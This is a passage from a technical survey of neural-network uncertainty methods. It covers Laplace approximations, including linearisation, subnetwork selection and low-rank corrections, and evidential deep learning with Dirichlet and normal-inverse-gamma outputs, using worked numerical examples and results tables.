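
ln p(D) ≈ −E(w*) + (P/2) ln 2π + ½ ln det Σ

where P is the number of weights. This needs no validation data. The last term penalises models that fit only within a narrow range of weights.

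Validation data from familiar inputs provide little information about how wide the posterior should be elsewhere. In the linear model from the previous section, the posterior precision matrix was [[11, 10], [10, 11]] because the data determined only the sum of the two weights. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10 increases the predictive variance from 0.095 to 0.100 at the familiar input (1, 1), but from 2 to 20 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1).

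Daxberger and colleagues report that earlier researchers found that, in practice, tuning on validation data left the approximation overconfident on outliers. Those researchers added a term that rewards high entropy on a set of out-of-distribution inputs. This can help, but a detection test on similar inputs then no longer measures how the method handles unexpected inputs.

Changing the prior also moves the minimum. In the two-weight network, raising the prior precision from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the best value of each weight from 0.949 to 0.707, where the output is 0.5. A Gaussian fitted after training stays centred on the old weights, where the output is 0.9. The alternative is to tune the prior repeatedly during training, but Daxberger and colleagues found that this worked reliably only when they treated all the weights as uncertain. Tuning during training also gives up the advantage of starting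 from a finished network.

### Why sampled weights predict badly

Networks sampled from the Gaussian can give much worse predictions than the trained network. At the minimum of the two-weight network, the Gauss–Newton matrix plus the prior precision is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The variance along the direction (1, −1) is 10, because a small step in that direction leaves the output almost unchanged. Larger steps do change it, since raising w₁ by t and lowering w₂ by t gives an output of 0.9 − t².

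The prediction is the average output over the Gaussian, which equals 0.9 plus the covariance of the two weights. The covariance is −4.74, so the prediction is −3.84, although the trained network outputs 0.9 and the training label is 1. Using the exact Hessian, [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]], gives −1.32, which is closer but still far from the label.

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) attributes this underfitting to the nonlinear network, which pushes the average prediction away from the MAP prediction. A richer Gaussian would not necessarily solve the problem. The usual solution is to make predictions with the linearised network

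f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

The linearised model's output is Gaussian, with mean f(x, w*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ. In the example, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 0.95. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) gives consistency as a further reason to predict with the linearised model, since the Gauss–Newton covariance corresponds to that model's posterior.

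Regression needs only the noise variance added to this covariance. Classification must also turn a Gaussian over raw scores into probabilities. For two classes with mean score μ and variance s², the probit approximation gives

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−μ/√(1 + πs²/8)))

A score of 3 with no variance corresponds to a probability of 0.953. With s² = 1 the probability falls to 0.927, and with s² = 10 to 0.794. The predicted class stays the same because the variance only moves the probability towards one half.

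Weber and colleagues compared sampling with linearisation on noisy data from a sine curve, using a small network with 50 hidden units per layer. The table gives the negative log-likelihood after they tuned the prior precision and noise variance to minimise it. The Lanczos algorithm finds the directions of highest curvature.

| Curvature | Linearised network | Sampled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, last layer | 0.448 | 0.540 |
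| Full matrix, all weights | 0.510 | 3.436 |
| Lanczos approximation, all weights | 0.501 | 2.868 |
| Diagonal, all weights | 2.578 | 2.499 |

Linearisation made a large difference for the full matrix and the Lanczos approximation, but not for the diagonal. For the last layer, predictions with and without linearisation should nearly agree, because the network's output is already linear in those weights. The remaining gap must come from sampling and tuning.

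In another experiment, sampled predictions were worse than guessing. *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) reports a negative log-likelihood on the MNIST digits of 2.42 for sampled Laplace, 0.96 for the linearised version and 0.17 for a deep ensemble. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 would score 2.30. Yet the sampled version had a calibration error of only 4.8%, compared with 29.4% for the linearised version and 10.5% for the ensemble. Reporting calibration alone could therefore hide a complete failure that comparing the likelihood with the original network's would reveal.

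Linearising a whole network requires the derivatives J(x) for every new input, which slows prediction. For the last layer, these derivatives are the features the network has already computed, so they require almost no extra computation. Gillis and Trappenberg note that most practical Laplace variants now cover only the last layer.

### Speed and detection in practice

Daxberger and colleagues recommend a Kronecker-factored approximation for the last layer, with the probit formula for classification. When they compared it with five alternatives on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it added negligible time to training and prediction. Deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took two to five times as long as an ordinary network. SWAG nearly doubled the training time, and its predictions, averaged over 30 samples, took more than ten times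 as long as an ordinary network's.

The Laplace approximation also added little memory, increasing the CIFAR-10 network's use from 11 megabytes to 12. Variational inference used 22 megabytes, an ensemble of five networks used 55, and SWAG used 440. Sampling the output scores instead of using the probit formula made Laplace predictions only about 20% slower, because the network still ran only once.

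These figures are the best evidence against the claim that Bayesian methods require too much computation, but they apply to the last-layer version, which helped only a little in detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table reports averages over three sets of unfamiliar images for each network. Daxberger and colleagues chose the full-matrix version, which uses the empirical Fisher, for its robustness to changes in the data.

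| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 network | AUROC, CIFAR-10 network | AUROC, MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 0.921 | 0.965 |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 69.0% | 0.922 | 0.962 |
| Last-layer Laplace, full matrix | 55.7% | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 65.4% | 0.940 | 0.975 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 | 0.958 |
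| Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 69.4% | 0.906 | 0.961 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 | 0.965 |

On CIFAR-10, the recommended version improved AUROC by 0.001, well within the reported margin of 0.005, while the ensemble improved it by 0.019. On MNIST, both Laplace versions scored slightly below the ordinary network. Average confidence on unfamiliar images fell from 76.1% to 69.0%, but lower confidence does not guarantee better detection. Variational inference reduced confidence to 58.8% and had the worst AUROC in the table. AUROC depends on how the images rank by confidence, and that ranking hardly changes if a method lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

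The last layer may be part of the explanation. Its uncertainty depends only on the features computed by the earlier layers, which the method treats as certain. If those layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, both images get the same variance.

The approximation was more useful for calibration. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST test images, it had the lowest expected calibration error of the methods compared and kept the original network's accuracy. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, it clearly improved on the ordinary network. The full-matrix version did best on these altered images but was slightly worse calibrated on clean ones.

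Daxberger and colleagues also tested last-layer Laplace on five datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, including tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite photographs from different years. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the ordinary networks and competitive with deep ensembles, but it was only competitive with temperature scaling, which is much simpler. A user who needs only calibrated probabilities may therefore not need a distribution over weights.

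### One peak, Gaussian and centred on a minimum

The Laplace approximation describes the posterior around only one peak. Missing another peak does no harm if it represents the same function. For example, the two-weight network has a second minimum at w₁ = w₂ = −0.949, where every prediction is the same as at the first. But when peaks represent different functions, the approximation misses the epistemic uncertainty that comes from differences between their predictions.

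Daxberger and colleagues cite their own results to argue that a single peak may be less limiting in practice than it seems. But the ensemble's better detection in those results is evidence against this, since separately trained networks can reach different peaks. A compromise is to fit a Laplace approximation to each member of an ensemble and mix the approximations, but this requires training several networks.

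*Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses Laplace approximations to propose samples from a posterior with several peaks, then reweights them to correct the approximation. In a small Bayesian neural network, the effective sample size approached the full 1,000 as the posterior became more concentrated. The test does not establish that the method would work with the enormous number of peaks in a large network's posterior.

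The Laplace approximation also assumes that the posterior is Gaussian. In the two-weight network, all weights with w₁w₂ = 0.9 give the same output, and they form a curve. A Gaussian can only stretch along a straight line tangent to that curve, so samples far from its mean land on weights that fit badly. Linearising the network keeps this problem from showing in the predictions, but it doesn't make the Gaussian a better description of the posterior.

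If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the gradient g of the summed loss is not zero, and the quadratic approximation has its lowest point at w* − H⁻¹g. At the early stopping point w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the Gauss–Newton version of this formula puts the lowest point at w₁ = w₂ = 1.04. A user can compute this shift to check how badly the zero-gradient assumption fails. Reichlin and colleagues found Laplace methods sensitive to the quality of the MAP solution and the size of the network, and they suggest this as a reason why their Laplace scores were worse than those in other studies.

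Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, note that the Laplace approximation becomes exact in certain infinite-width limits. For ordinary networks, they know of no general guarantee that it matches the whole posterior, and they recommend treating it as a local description of uncertainty around one solution.

### Why a subset of weights gives too little variance

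Raha and colleagues prove that treating only some of the weights as uncertain underestimates the predictive variance of the full linearised Laplace approximation. Their theorem concerns an idealised variance averaged over inputs like those in training. Adding weights to the subset can only increase this variance, so the gap narrows as the subset grows. The result holds however the subset is chosen, including when it is the last layer.

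The linear model with precision matrix [[11, 10], [10, 11]] illustrates the effect. If we treat only the first weight as uncertain and fix the second at its MAP value, the first weight has variance 1/11 = 0.091, which is also the predictive variance at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The full approximation gives a similar variance at (1, 1), 2/21 = 0.095, but at (1, −1) it gives 2, which is 22 times the subset's value. The subset approximation is therefore too narrow at both inputs, whereas the mean-field approximation was too wide at (1, 1).

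The general reason is an identity from linear algebra. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, and split it into a part g_S for the uncertain weights and g_R for the fixed ones. With the precision matrix H split in the same way, the full variance is

gᵀH⁻¹g = g_SᵀH_SS⁻¹g_S + rᵀC⁻¹r

where r = g_R − H_RS H_SS⁻¹ g_S and C = H_RR − H_RS H_SS⁻¹ H_SR. The first term on the right is the variance from the subset. The second is never negative, and it is 21/11 = 1.91 at (1, −1). It is large when fixing the remaining weights removes a way for the prediction to change that the data had left open.

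The comparison assumes the same prior for both approximations. Users often tune the prior precision separately for the last layer, and a wider prior can make up for some of the missing variance. But it cannot restore uncertainty about the earlier layers, so the total variance may still be too small at the inputs where those layers matter most.

### Choosing better weights or directions

An earlier method, which Raha and colleagues call Subnet Diagonal, keeps the weights with the largest estimated variances. These tend to be weights that barely affect the output, because the data constrain them least. Suppose there are ten examples, the prior and noise variances are 1, and the weights are uncorrelated. A weight with a squared gradient of 1 has a variance of 1/11 = 0.091 and adds 0.091 to the predictive variance. A weight with a squared gradient of 0.01 has a variance of 0.909 but adds only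 0.009.

Raha and colleagues propose Gradient-Laplace, which keeps the weights with the largest average squared gradients. They prove that, for a certain symmetric pattern of correlations between gradients, Gradient-Laplace selects the best subset of a given size as the amount of data grows, while Subnet Diagonal selects the worst. Greedy-Laplace refines the choice by accounting for correlations between the selected weights.

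Both new methods came closer to the full approximation than the older ones in tests on a 98,801-weight network that predicts the release year of songs and on a 1.73-million-weight image classifier. On the song data, the 95% intervals from Subnet Diagonal contained too few of the true values at every subset size. The new methods approached the coverage of a deep ensemble when the subset was large enough.

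Choosing weights by their gradients on training data can weaken out-of-distribution detection. Gradient-Laplace would leave out the weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image, although those weights matter when one of those pixels lights up in a new image. The theorems do not cover this case because they concern quality on inputs like those in training.

Low-rank methods keep only a few directions, each a combination of many weights. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) points out that stopping the Lanczos algorithm early assigns zero variance to every direction it has not explored. Those directions include the ones with the lowest curvature, and therefore the highest variance. In the linear model, the highest curvature is 21, along (1, 1). Keeping only that direction gives the correct variance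 at (1, 1) but a variance of zero at (1, −1), where it should be 2.

Fifen and colleagues estimate the average variance of the unexplored directions and add it back, together with a term that links them to the explored ones. They tested this on a clothing classifier with 11,878 weights, small enough that they could compute the full Laplace approximation for comparison. The corrected Gaussian was almost identical to the full one, and its likelihood and calibration matched within the margin of error. The software from Weber and colleagues takes a simpler approach and gives every unexplored direction the variance of the prior.

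*Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) chooses subspace directions by their effect on predictions instead of their variance in weight space. Earlier work with subspaces of at most ten dimensions had produced posteriors so narrow that researchers had to widen them with a temperature. The 2025 paper reports good approximations without this adjustment and without keeping thousands of parameters.

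Reichlin and colleagues drop the Gaussian. Their method, MetricBNN, makes copies of the trained network, pushes each copy's weights in a random direction, and uses a few steps of gradient descent to bring them back to a low loss. Repeating this traces out curved regions of low-loss weights, and a second network learns to generate more samples from them. On MNIST, MetricBNN reached a negative log-likelihood of 0.12, better than the ensemble's 0.17. However, how far the samples spread depends on the number and size of the pushes, which Bayes' rule does not set, so the width of the distribution needs separate justification.

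### When a crude covariance is good enough

A more accurate covariance does not always improve predictions. When Weber and colleagues tuned the prior precision in the sine-curve experiment by a grid search on the marginal likelihood, the linearised diagonal version had a negative log-likelihood of 0.769, better than the 0.846 of the full matrix. The diagonal version did far worse with other tuning methods, so the choice of prior precision mattered more than the structure of the matrix.

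Daxberger and colleagues compared three structures on a small clothing classifier. They concluded from their wider set of tests that diagonal approximations perform significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones.

| Curvature, all weights | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker-factored | 0.282 | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full matrix | 0.285 | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

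The Kronecker-factored version matched the full matrix in likelihood and took half as long, but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Likelihood on familiar test data changes little when the covariance is wrong in directions that those data do not reach. A developer who compares variants by likelihood alone may therefore discard the part of the covariance needed to detect unfamiliar images.

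*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* goes further by giving every weight the same variance, with no correlations. The argument is that large networks have low curvature in most directions, so the prior precision dominates there and the posterior covariance is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The variance of a prediction then depends only on the size of its gradient.

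The paper tested this on small problems by comparing the ranking of inputs with one from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of samplers that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. On two classification problems with nonlinear boundaries, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.44 with equal variances and 0.70 and 0.46 with a Laplace approximation, so curvature added almost nothing. On nonlinear regression, curvature raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

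In the linear model, equal variances of 1 give a predictive variance of 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Only one of the two directions has high curvature, but the data determined that direction, and ignoring its curvature gives the familiar input the same variance as the unfamiliar one. The same can happen in a large network if the gradients of familiar inputs lie mostly in its few directions of high curvature, even when the identity matrix is accurate in nearly all the others.

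## Training a network to output a Dirichlet distribution

Unlike variational inference and the Laplace approximation, evidential deep learning keeps a single value for each weight and trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities. The training labels don't include how uncertain the network should be, so the width of the distribution depends heavily on the training loss.

### Reading outputs as evidence

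A Dirichlet distribution over K classes has one positive parameter α_k per class (unrelated to the α used earlier for the spread of a Gaussian prior). Its density at the probabilities p_1, …, p_K is proportional to

p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

Let S be the sum of the parameters α_k. The probability of class k has mean m_k = α_k/S and variance m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1), so for the same means, a larger S gives a narrower distribution. If every parameter is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely.

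The parameters of a Dirichlet distribution behave like counts. If the prior for three classes is uniform, with parameters (1, 1, 1), and we observe nine labels, all of the first class, Bayes' rule gives the parameters (10, 1, 1). *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) applies this arithmetic to network outputs. It replaces the softmax with a non-negative function, such as ReLU, and treats each output as the evidence e_k for one class, so that α_k = e_k + 1. Its measure of ignorance is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the α_k. This measure comes from subjective logic, a formal theory of belief, and later papers call it vacuity.

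Evidence of (9, 0, 0) gives the parameters (10, 1, 1), which sum to 12. The predicted probabilities are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, or about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. The reported ignorance is 3/12 = 0.25.

| Evidence | Parameters | Total | Predicted probabilities | Reported ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.000 |
| (30, 30, 30) | (31, 31, 31) | 93 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.032 |
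| (9, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 1) | 12 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.250 |
| (99, 9, 9) | (100, 10, 10) | 120 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.025 |

An ordinary classifier could not distinguish the first two rows, or the last two. The value of u also depends on the number of classes. The same evidence of 9 for one class out of ten gives u = 10/19 = 0.53, so a threshold chosen for one task does not carry over to a task with a different number of classes. The network learns its evidence by minimising a loss, not by counting similar training examples, and researchers dispute whether the result measures ignorance at all.

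Adding 1 to the evidence also limits the distribution's shape, because a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all at least 1 cannot have two separate peaks. For example, it cannot represent a case where half of the plausible networks give a class a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) replaces the single Dirichlet distribution with a weighted mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, each with extra evidence for a different class. The network needs additional outputs but still runs only once per prediction.

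### Losses for labelled examples

Ordinary cross-entropy does not determine the total S. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that if each parameter is the exponential of a raw score, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is exactly the softmax of the scores. Multiplying every parameter by ten multiplies S by ten but leaves the mean, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

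Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses, each with an exact formula, and added a penalty on misleading evidence. The table gives the values of the losses for three classes. Here y is the correct class, t_k is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs.

| Loss | Formula | (10, 1, 1), first class correct | (100, 10, 10), first class correct | (10, 1, 1), second class correct |
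|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss of the mean | ln S − ln α_y | 0.182 | 0.182 | 2.485 |
| Expected cross-entropy | ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) | 0.191 | 0.183 | 3.020 |
| Expected squared error | Σ (t_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) | 0.064 | 0.044 | 1.564 |
| KL penalty | See below | 0 | 2.201 | 2.289 |

The penalty is the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet distribution from the uniform one, computed after setting the correct class's parameter to 1. Only evidence for the other classes therefore increases the penalty, and it does so even when the prediction is right. Sensoy and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, because applying it in full from the start could have driven the evidence for misclassified examples to zero before the network had learned to classify them.

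"Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty" uses the squared error because the other two losses tested produced excessive evidence and less stable training. The resulting network was 99.3% accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. On five classes of CIFAR-10, it was 83% accurate, compared with 76% for the ordinary network, 79% for a deep ensemble and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout.

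The evidential network was also much less confident than the others on unfamiliar images, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. But that comparison used only unfamiliar images, so a network that was unsure about everything would have scored best. A separate test on familiar images is more informative because accuracy rose as the network rejected predictions with high u.

### Training with unfamiliar examples

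The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales learn from examples when to output high uncertainty. The training target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution centred on the correct class for each labelled image, and a uniform Dirichlet distribution for each out-of-distribution image. The loss is the KL divergence between the target and the output. The later paper *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) swaps the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

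The developer has to choose the total for the sharp target, and also has to move a little probability to the wrong classes because a target with all its probability on one class makes the loss hard to optimise. With three classes, a total of 100 and a probability of 0.01 for each wrong class, the target is (98, 1, 1). The amount of evidence the network outputs for familiar images therefore depends largely on the total the developer chose.

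Prior Networks also need unfamiliar examples during training. The true distribution of such inputs is unknown, and *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes a different real dataset as the standard substitute.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a Prior Network detected photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for the entropy of an ordinary network. That score used the width of the Dirichlet distribution, but the highest class probability from the same Prior Network reached 0.981, so the width added little. The width helped more when classes were hard to tell apart. When Malinin and Gales added strong noise to handwritten digits, the width still separated the digits from characters of other alphabets with an AUROC of 0.998, while the AUROC for the ordinary network's entropy fell to 0.584.

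A Prior Network may fail to detect kinds of unfamiliar input that it wasn't trained on. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) trained a Prior Network on digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar examples. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which 100% is perfect. The network scored 100% on clothing and 78% on Japanese characters. Its score on the characters fell to 9% when their pixel values were left between 0 and 255 instead of being rescaled to between 0 and 1. Prior Networks can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data.

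### Evidence from a density model

Posterior Networks avoid the need for unfamiliar examples by estimating how common an input is among the training data. An encoder network turns the input into a short list of numbers, z. For each class, a normalising flow (a flexible model of a probability density) estimates how densely that class's training examples lie around z. The evidence for class c is

e_c = N_c × p(z|c)

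where N_c is the number of training examples in the class. With 5,000 examples, a density of 0.002 gives evidence of 10, and a density of 0.0000002 gives 0.001. Each density integrates to 1, so the evidence for a class, added up over all values of z, equals its number of training examples. High evidence in one region has to be balanced by low evidence elsewhere. This limit applies to z and not to the input itself, so an unfamiliar image can still get high evidence if the encoder places it among familiar ones.

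The loss is the expected cross-entropy minus the weighted entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. The entropy term discourages overly narrow distributions. If its weight is 1, minimising the loss is the same as maximising the evidence lower bound under a uniform prior. Charpentier and colleagues used a weight of only 0.00001, so their networks did not optimise that bound. The developer also has to choose the type of density model and the number of dimensions of z, and too many dimensions made the results worse.

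With VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a Posterior Network scored 77.7% at detecting images of house numbers using total evidence, while Monte Carlo dropout scored 53.6% using the variance of its predictions. The Posterior Network was also more accurate, at 84.9% against 82.8%. Its detection score was slightly higher, at 80.2%, when using its highest class probability instead of total evidence.

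### Evidential regression

For regression, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that the target has Gaussian noise with unknown mean μ and variance σ². The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, a and b, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution over those two unknowns. The prediction is γ, and the two uncertainties, expressed as variances, are

aleatoric = b/(a − 1)

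epistemic = b/(ν(a − 1))

Here ν acts as the number of imaginary observations behind the mean. Averaging over μ and σ² gives a Student-t distribution for the target, and the loss is its negative log-likelihood plus λ|y − γ|(2ν + a). The extra term penalises high evidence when the prediction is wrong. With λ = 0 the network is overconfident, and a large λ inflates the uncertainty. On nine small datasets, the method matched or beat dropout and ensembles in likelihood.

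Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that this loss cannot determine the two uncertainties. The Student-t distribution depends on ν and b only through b(1 + ν)/ν, so different pairs with the same value of this expression fit the data equally well. The table shows three such pairs, all with a = 3.

| ν | b | b(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | 2ν + a |
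|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The likelihood is the same in every row, although the first and last rows reverse the two uncertainties. For any prediction error, the penalty is smallest when ν is smallest, so the loss favours moving ν towards zero even though the data don't support a smaller ν.

In practice, training stops before ν gets there. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on a cubic curve with noise of standard deviation 3. Large errors in the first epochs pushed ν down faster, so the final epistemic uncertainty mostly reflected how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. This uncertainty rose outside the training range, as a user would want. The aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3.

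Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic and that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful. They still consider it valuable when a high score is used only to refer a case to a person. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) takes the same result as a sign that the method's success is an artefact of optimisation.

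### Examples that produce no gradient

A classifier's raw output o can be negative but evidence cannot, so the last layer applies a function that makes the output non-negative. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) compares three such functions, ReLU, softplus (ln(1 + e^o)) and the exponential e^o. The gradient for a raw output is proportional to the function's slope. ReLU's slope is zero for every negative output, and the slopes of the other two approach zero as the evidence approaches zero. A training example with zero evidence for every class therefore produces no gradient, even though the network has the most to learn from its label.

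If all three raw outputs are −5, the gradient for the correct class has a magnitude of 0.0045 with the exponential activation and the log loss. With an ordinary softmax it is 0.667, about 150 times larger. The KL penalty does not help, because it only reduces evidence for the wrong classes, which moves examples closer to zero evidence.

Pandey and Yu demonstrated the failure with four handwritten digits. A ReLU network trained on the expected squared error learned two of them, assigned zero evidence to the other two, and stayed at 50% accuracy. A softmax network soon classified all four correctly. The next table shows their results on CIFAR-100.

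| Loss | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Exponential with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 31.5% | 15.7% | 43.0% | 75.7% |
| Expected cross-entropy | 68.6% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Log loss of the mean | 61.3% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The extra term is −u ln e_y, with u treated as a constant when computing gradients. With the exponential, it adds a gradient of size u to the correct class's raw output, and this gradient is largest when there is no evidence. The term restored accuracy with the squared error, the loss Sensoy and colleagues preferred. With either of the other losses, switching to the exponential recovered nearly all the accuracy by itself.

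A strong KL penalty makes the extra term more important. With a penalty weight of 1, Pandey and Yu found that average evidence per class was at most 0.01 for all 50,000 training images with ReLU, 59% with softplus and 97% with the exponential, but for only 0.06% once they added the term.

The follow-up, Pandey, Choi and Yu's *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (December 2025), extends the term to other output functions. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 55.5% with ReLU, 75.8% with the exponential, and 76.0% with the exponential and the new term. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 33.1%, 90.0% and 90.6%. The term made a much larger difference when labels were scarce. With five labelled images for each of 100 classes, it raised the exponential version's accuracy from 49.1% to 77.0%, while ReLU stayed at 1%, no better than guessing.

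The experiments also show why developers can't simply remove the KL penalty. Without it, vacuity stayed low on images altered to mislead the network. With a penalty weight of 1, the original method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 34.3%, but its calibration error was only 1.6% because it gave nearly uniform probabilities for many images. The new method stayed about 70% accurate but had a calibration error of 26.4% because its confidence was far below its accuracy. Pandey and colleagues leave this underconfidence to future work.

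### What evidential training costs

Evidential methods and last-layer Laplace approximations need only one run of the network per prediction, which takes less computation than the other intrinsic methods covered so far. Amini and colleagues measured about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction for an evidential network, compared with 3 to 4 milliseconds for dropout and ensembles that ran five predictions in parallel. Evidential methods also train only one network, of nearly the usual size. The main version of Posterior Networks, for example, adds only 80 parameters per class.

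The work for the developer varies more between methods.

| Method | New output | Main settings to choose | Unfamiliar examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues | Evidence for each class | Penalty strength and schedule | No |
| Malinin and Gales | Dirichlet parameters | Target total and smoothing | Yes |
| Charpentier and colleagues | Density model for each class | Length of z, density model, entropy weight | No |
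| Amini and colleagues | Four numbers per target | Penalty strength | No |

All four methods, in their standard form, require training the whole network with a new loss; replacing the softmax of a trained classifier is not enough. Raw scores of (2, 0, 0) and (7, 5, 5) give the same softmax probabilities, so ordinary training does not favor either. But using the exponential of each score as evidence gives u = 0.24 for the first set and u = 0.002 for the second.

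Tuning can use up much of the training compute saved by not using a deep ensemble. Searching over five penalty strengths takes five training runs, as many as an ensemble of five networks. Each prediction still needs only one forward pass instead of five.

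## Why the learned Dirichlet does not measure what the model does not know

A Dirichlet distribution that represents epistemic uncertainty must get narrower as the training set grows. Under most evidential losses for classification, the learned Dirichlet does not. With plenty of data and a flexible network, its width depends on the penalty strength the developer chose, not on the number of examples.

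### A target without a sample size

The proof appears in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, where Shen, Ryu and colleagues first show that several evidential losses are really one. Take the expected cross-entropy plus λ times the KL divergence of the predicted Dirichlet distribution q from the uniform one. Dividing by λ doesn't move the minimum. With ν = 1/λ, the loss for one example with label y becomes

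ν E_q[−ln p_y] + KL(q ‖ uniform)

Up to a constant, this is the KL divergence of q from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter is 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class. With three classes, λ = 0.01 and a label of the first class, this target is (101, 1, 1), so one label counts as 100 observations. Posterior Networks have the same loss, because the divergence from a uniform distribution is minus the entropy plus a constant. The 2019 version of Prior Networks also minimises this divergence on labelled examples, but the developer sets ν directly.

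Now consider an input x whose true class probabilities are η(x). Examples there carry different labels and so have different targets. The average divergence of q from these targets equals, up to a constant, its divergence from a single Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the average of theirs. That distribution is the optimum:

α(x) = α₀ + ν η(x)

Here α₀ holds the prior's parameters, all equal to 1. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

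For η = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the optimum is (8, 3, 2) with λ = 0.1 and (71, 21, 11) with λ = 0.01. The table gives the standard deviation of the first class's probability. For comparison, it includes a posterior that starts from the uniform distribution and adds 1 for every label observed at that input, assuming the labels occur in the proportions η.

| Labels observed at the input | Posterior from counts | Evidential, λ = 0.1 | Evidential, λ = 0.01 | Evidential, λ = 0.0001 |
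|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Each evidential column is right for only one sample size. The default in the paper's experiments, λ = 0.0001, gives the width that 10,000 labels at the same input would justify. Charpentier and colleagues use a weight of 0.00001, which corresponds to 100,000 labels at every familiar input if their density model is flexible enough to reach that target. That is twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

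Changing λ also changes how the prediction's uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The true aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of η, which is 0.802. The expected entropy under the optimal Dirichlet distribution is 0.810 with λ = 0.01 and 0.854 with λ = 0.1. The mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, is 0.010 and 0.071 respectively, although it should be zero with unlimited data.

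The problem arises because an evidential loss applies its penalty once per example, so the penalty grows along with the data term. When variational inference fits a distribution over weights, the KL penalty counts once for the whole dataset, so the data outweigh it as they accumulate. For n labels at a single input, setting λ = 1/n in the evidential loss would give ν = n and recover the exact posterior. In a real dataset, the number of relevant examples varies from one input to the next, so no single λ can recover the posterior at every input.

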